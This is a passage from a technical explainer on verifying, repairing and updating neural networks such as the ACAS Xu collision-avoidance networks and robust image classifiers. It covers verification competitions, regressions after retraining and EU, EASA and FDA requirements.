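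Sotoudeh and Thakur also applied the method to the ACAS Xu network that had broken the rule about large vertical separation. The method has to list every region in which the network is linear. For a network of this size they could do this only in two dimensions, so they repaired ten flat slices of the five-dimensional input region. They could repair the network only by changing its last layer. The guarantee does not cover the space between the slices, so the developer would still need a verifier to check the whole rule.

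Other direct repairs lack such a guarantee. *DeepProv* (2025) repairs individual neurons in image classifiers and reports that accuracy under attack rose by about 55% on average. The repairs worked best against the attack they targeted and helped only partly against others, so repaired networks need to be tested against new attacks, just as retrained ones do.

### What proofs still leave open

Verification programs have become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes per network to check the rule about an approaching intruder. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists times of about 1 to 30 seconds for most programs on a series of ACAS Xu problems, though on different hardware.

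Larger networks are still hard to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe neural network verification as an open problem. The competition's benchmarks ranged from ACAS Xu to image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean the competing programs could prove much about it. The language models in the latent adversarial training experiments had up to 8 billion weights.

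Proofs also take longer for larger input regions. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that an ACAS Xu network's advisory stayed the same for changes of up to 0.01 around one input point, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1. For larger regions, developers may have to accept a weaker result. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a rule. A competing exact method timed out on every ACAS Xu test. The bounds are useful when a network does break the rule, because a single counterexample doesn't show how often violations occur, but they depend on the assumed distribution of encounters.

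Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss a rule's limits by a small tolerance, so one program could prove that the rule held while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the rule's conditions exactly and ran the network in one fixed software version to check the output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to a limit can still change class on a different system. A developer should therefore repeat the check with the software and hardware that will run the network, and leave a safety margin around each limit.

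Every proof also needs a written rule. Engineers could write ten rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. No one has a formula for all the images that show a pedestrian, so proofs about images usually cover small changes around chosen examples. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that such proofs can never establish robustness everywhere. If a classifier gives different answers to two inputs, its answer must change at some point on the straight line between them. Inputs just before and after that point are closer together than any chosen ε, so every classifier with continuous inputs and more than one answer is not robust at some inputs.

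Even a perfect classifier fails such a test near the true boundary, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. A sensible requirement has to exclude inputs near that boundary, so the developer has to know roughly where it is.

The largest gap in these checks is that they cover single decisions rather than a whole flight. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input, so a series of advisories could end in a collision even if each one obeyed all ten rules. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

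For small control systems, researchers can prove safety over time with a barrier certificate, a function that is negative at all permitted starting states and positive at all unsafe ones. If a verifier can show that the function's value never goes from negative to positive as the system runs, the system never becomes unsafe. The proof also needs a model of how the aircraft and the intruder move, and it may not hold in practice if that model is inaccurate.

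*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) addresses obstacles that appear once such a system is in use. The method repairs the certificate in a box around each new obstacle and leaves the rest unchanged, to try to preserve more of the original performance than full retraining would. Its four test systems include a swinging pendulum and a car climbing a hill, which are much simpler than an encounter between two aircraft. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also combines repair with verification, and reports the total time in hours.

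### Inputs that become vulnerable after an update

When a proof is not feasible, a developer can at least compare the retrained network with the one it replaces. Overall scores are not enough for this because they can improve even when the update introduces regressions, the software engineering term for new failures in cases that used to work. For example, an update that corrects 100 errors and introduces 80 new ones still raises accuracy.

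In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues measured such regressions under attack. They counted an input as a robustness negative flip if their attack found no adversarial example against the old network but found one against the new network. They ran a separate 50-step attack on each network, so the new network was tested on examples made specifically against it.

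One study compared seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench on 2,000 test images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In every case where a more robust network replaced a less robust one, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the images became vulnerable.

In the worst case, the new network's error rate under attack was 40.65%, slightly better than the old network's 41.55%. This was a net improvement of 18 images out of 2,000, but results changed for 270 images, of which 144 became robust and 126 became vulnerable.

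In these updates, the new network had a different design from the old one. Retraining the same network might change fewer answers, as seems to have happened with the story classifier of Ziegler and colleagues. Some flips may also be due to chance, because an attack can miss an adversarial example in the old network and find a similar one in the new one.

The remedy that Angioni and colleagues propose starts from the new network and continues adversarial training with two additional terms. For an adversarial example $x'$ with correct label $y$, the loss is

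$$\gamma\,L(y,f(x'))+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|f(x')-f_{\text{new}}(x')\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,c(x')\,\|f(x')-f_{\text{old}}(x')\|^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the network in training, $f_{\text{new}}$ is a frozen copy of the new network and $f_{\text{old}}$ is the old network. The factor $c(x')$ is 1 if the old network classifies $x'$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The second term preserves the new network's strengths, and the third trains $f$ to match the old network only where the old network was correct. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ sum to 1.

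The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with simply installing the new network. Negative numbers are improvements. The table also includes an earlier method that protects ordinary accuracy but does not account for attacks.

| Method and dataset | Ordinary error | Newly misclassified images | Error under attack | Newly vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method, CIFAR-10 | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |
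| Proposed method, ImageNet | −0.39 | −0.55 | −1.61 | −0.66 |
| Earlier method, CIFAR-10 | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Earlier method, ImageNet | −3.08 | −0.30 | +22.50 | +14.85 |

A check of ordinary accuracy can be misleading. The earlier method reduced ordinary errors the most but made many more images vulnerable to attack.

The proposed method avoids this damage but does little to solve the original problem. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average share of newly vulnerable images by 0.18 percentage points, and the share rose in three of the ten updates. In the worst case described above, it lowered the number of these images from 126 to 120. The researchers estimate that each measured share has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

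For now, measuring regressions is more useful than this method of preventing them. A developer can keep a fixed set of inputs, attack the old and new networks separately, and examine every input on which the new network does worse. Whether each input's result improved or worsened matters more than the total change. On a power grid, a developer might reject an update because the new network classifies a single unsafe operating point as safe when the old one did not, even if the average improved.

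### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for the data and robustness of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and decide how to address them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate.

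These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

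The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance for aircraft in 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Applicants first define the operational design domain of the machine-learning component. The data is complete if it sufficiently covers that domain, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the component will receive in operation.

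These two requirements can conflict, because a dataset with enough dangerous encounters to be complete no longer contains them at their natural frequency. A developer can satisfy both by training on the enriched data and estimating performance in service with either importance weights or a separate test set that has natural frequencies. EASA also asks applicants to verify that the trained model is stable and remains robust in adverse conditions.

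In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for retraining medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the method for making and testing them, including how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model and evaluate the result. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided that each update passes the tests in the plan.

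Such a plan can let a harmful update through if its tests are too weak. Suppose the tests for a chest X-ray network required only that its overall AUC not fall. An updated network could then pass even if it got better at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain but worse in patients without one. A better plan would also limit any loss of performance in each important subgroup and on cases that the previous version got right.

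None of these three frameworks sets a general figure for how many examples of a rare dangerous state the data must contain, how large a perturbation the network must withstand, how much computing a tester must use on new attacks, or how many inputs may become vulnerable after an update. The AI Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative" or "appropriate" in numbers, and EASA and the FDA expect applicants to propose and justify criteria for their own systems.

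Developers therefore have to choose these figures themselves, and the choice determines how much testing they need. To show at 95% confidence that a retrained grid classifier accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe points near the limit, they have to test it on about 3,000 independent unsafe points from that region and find no errors. For 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 points. The points also have to be new, because any point used in retraining is no longer independent evidence.
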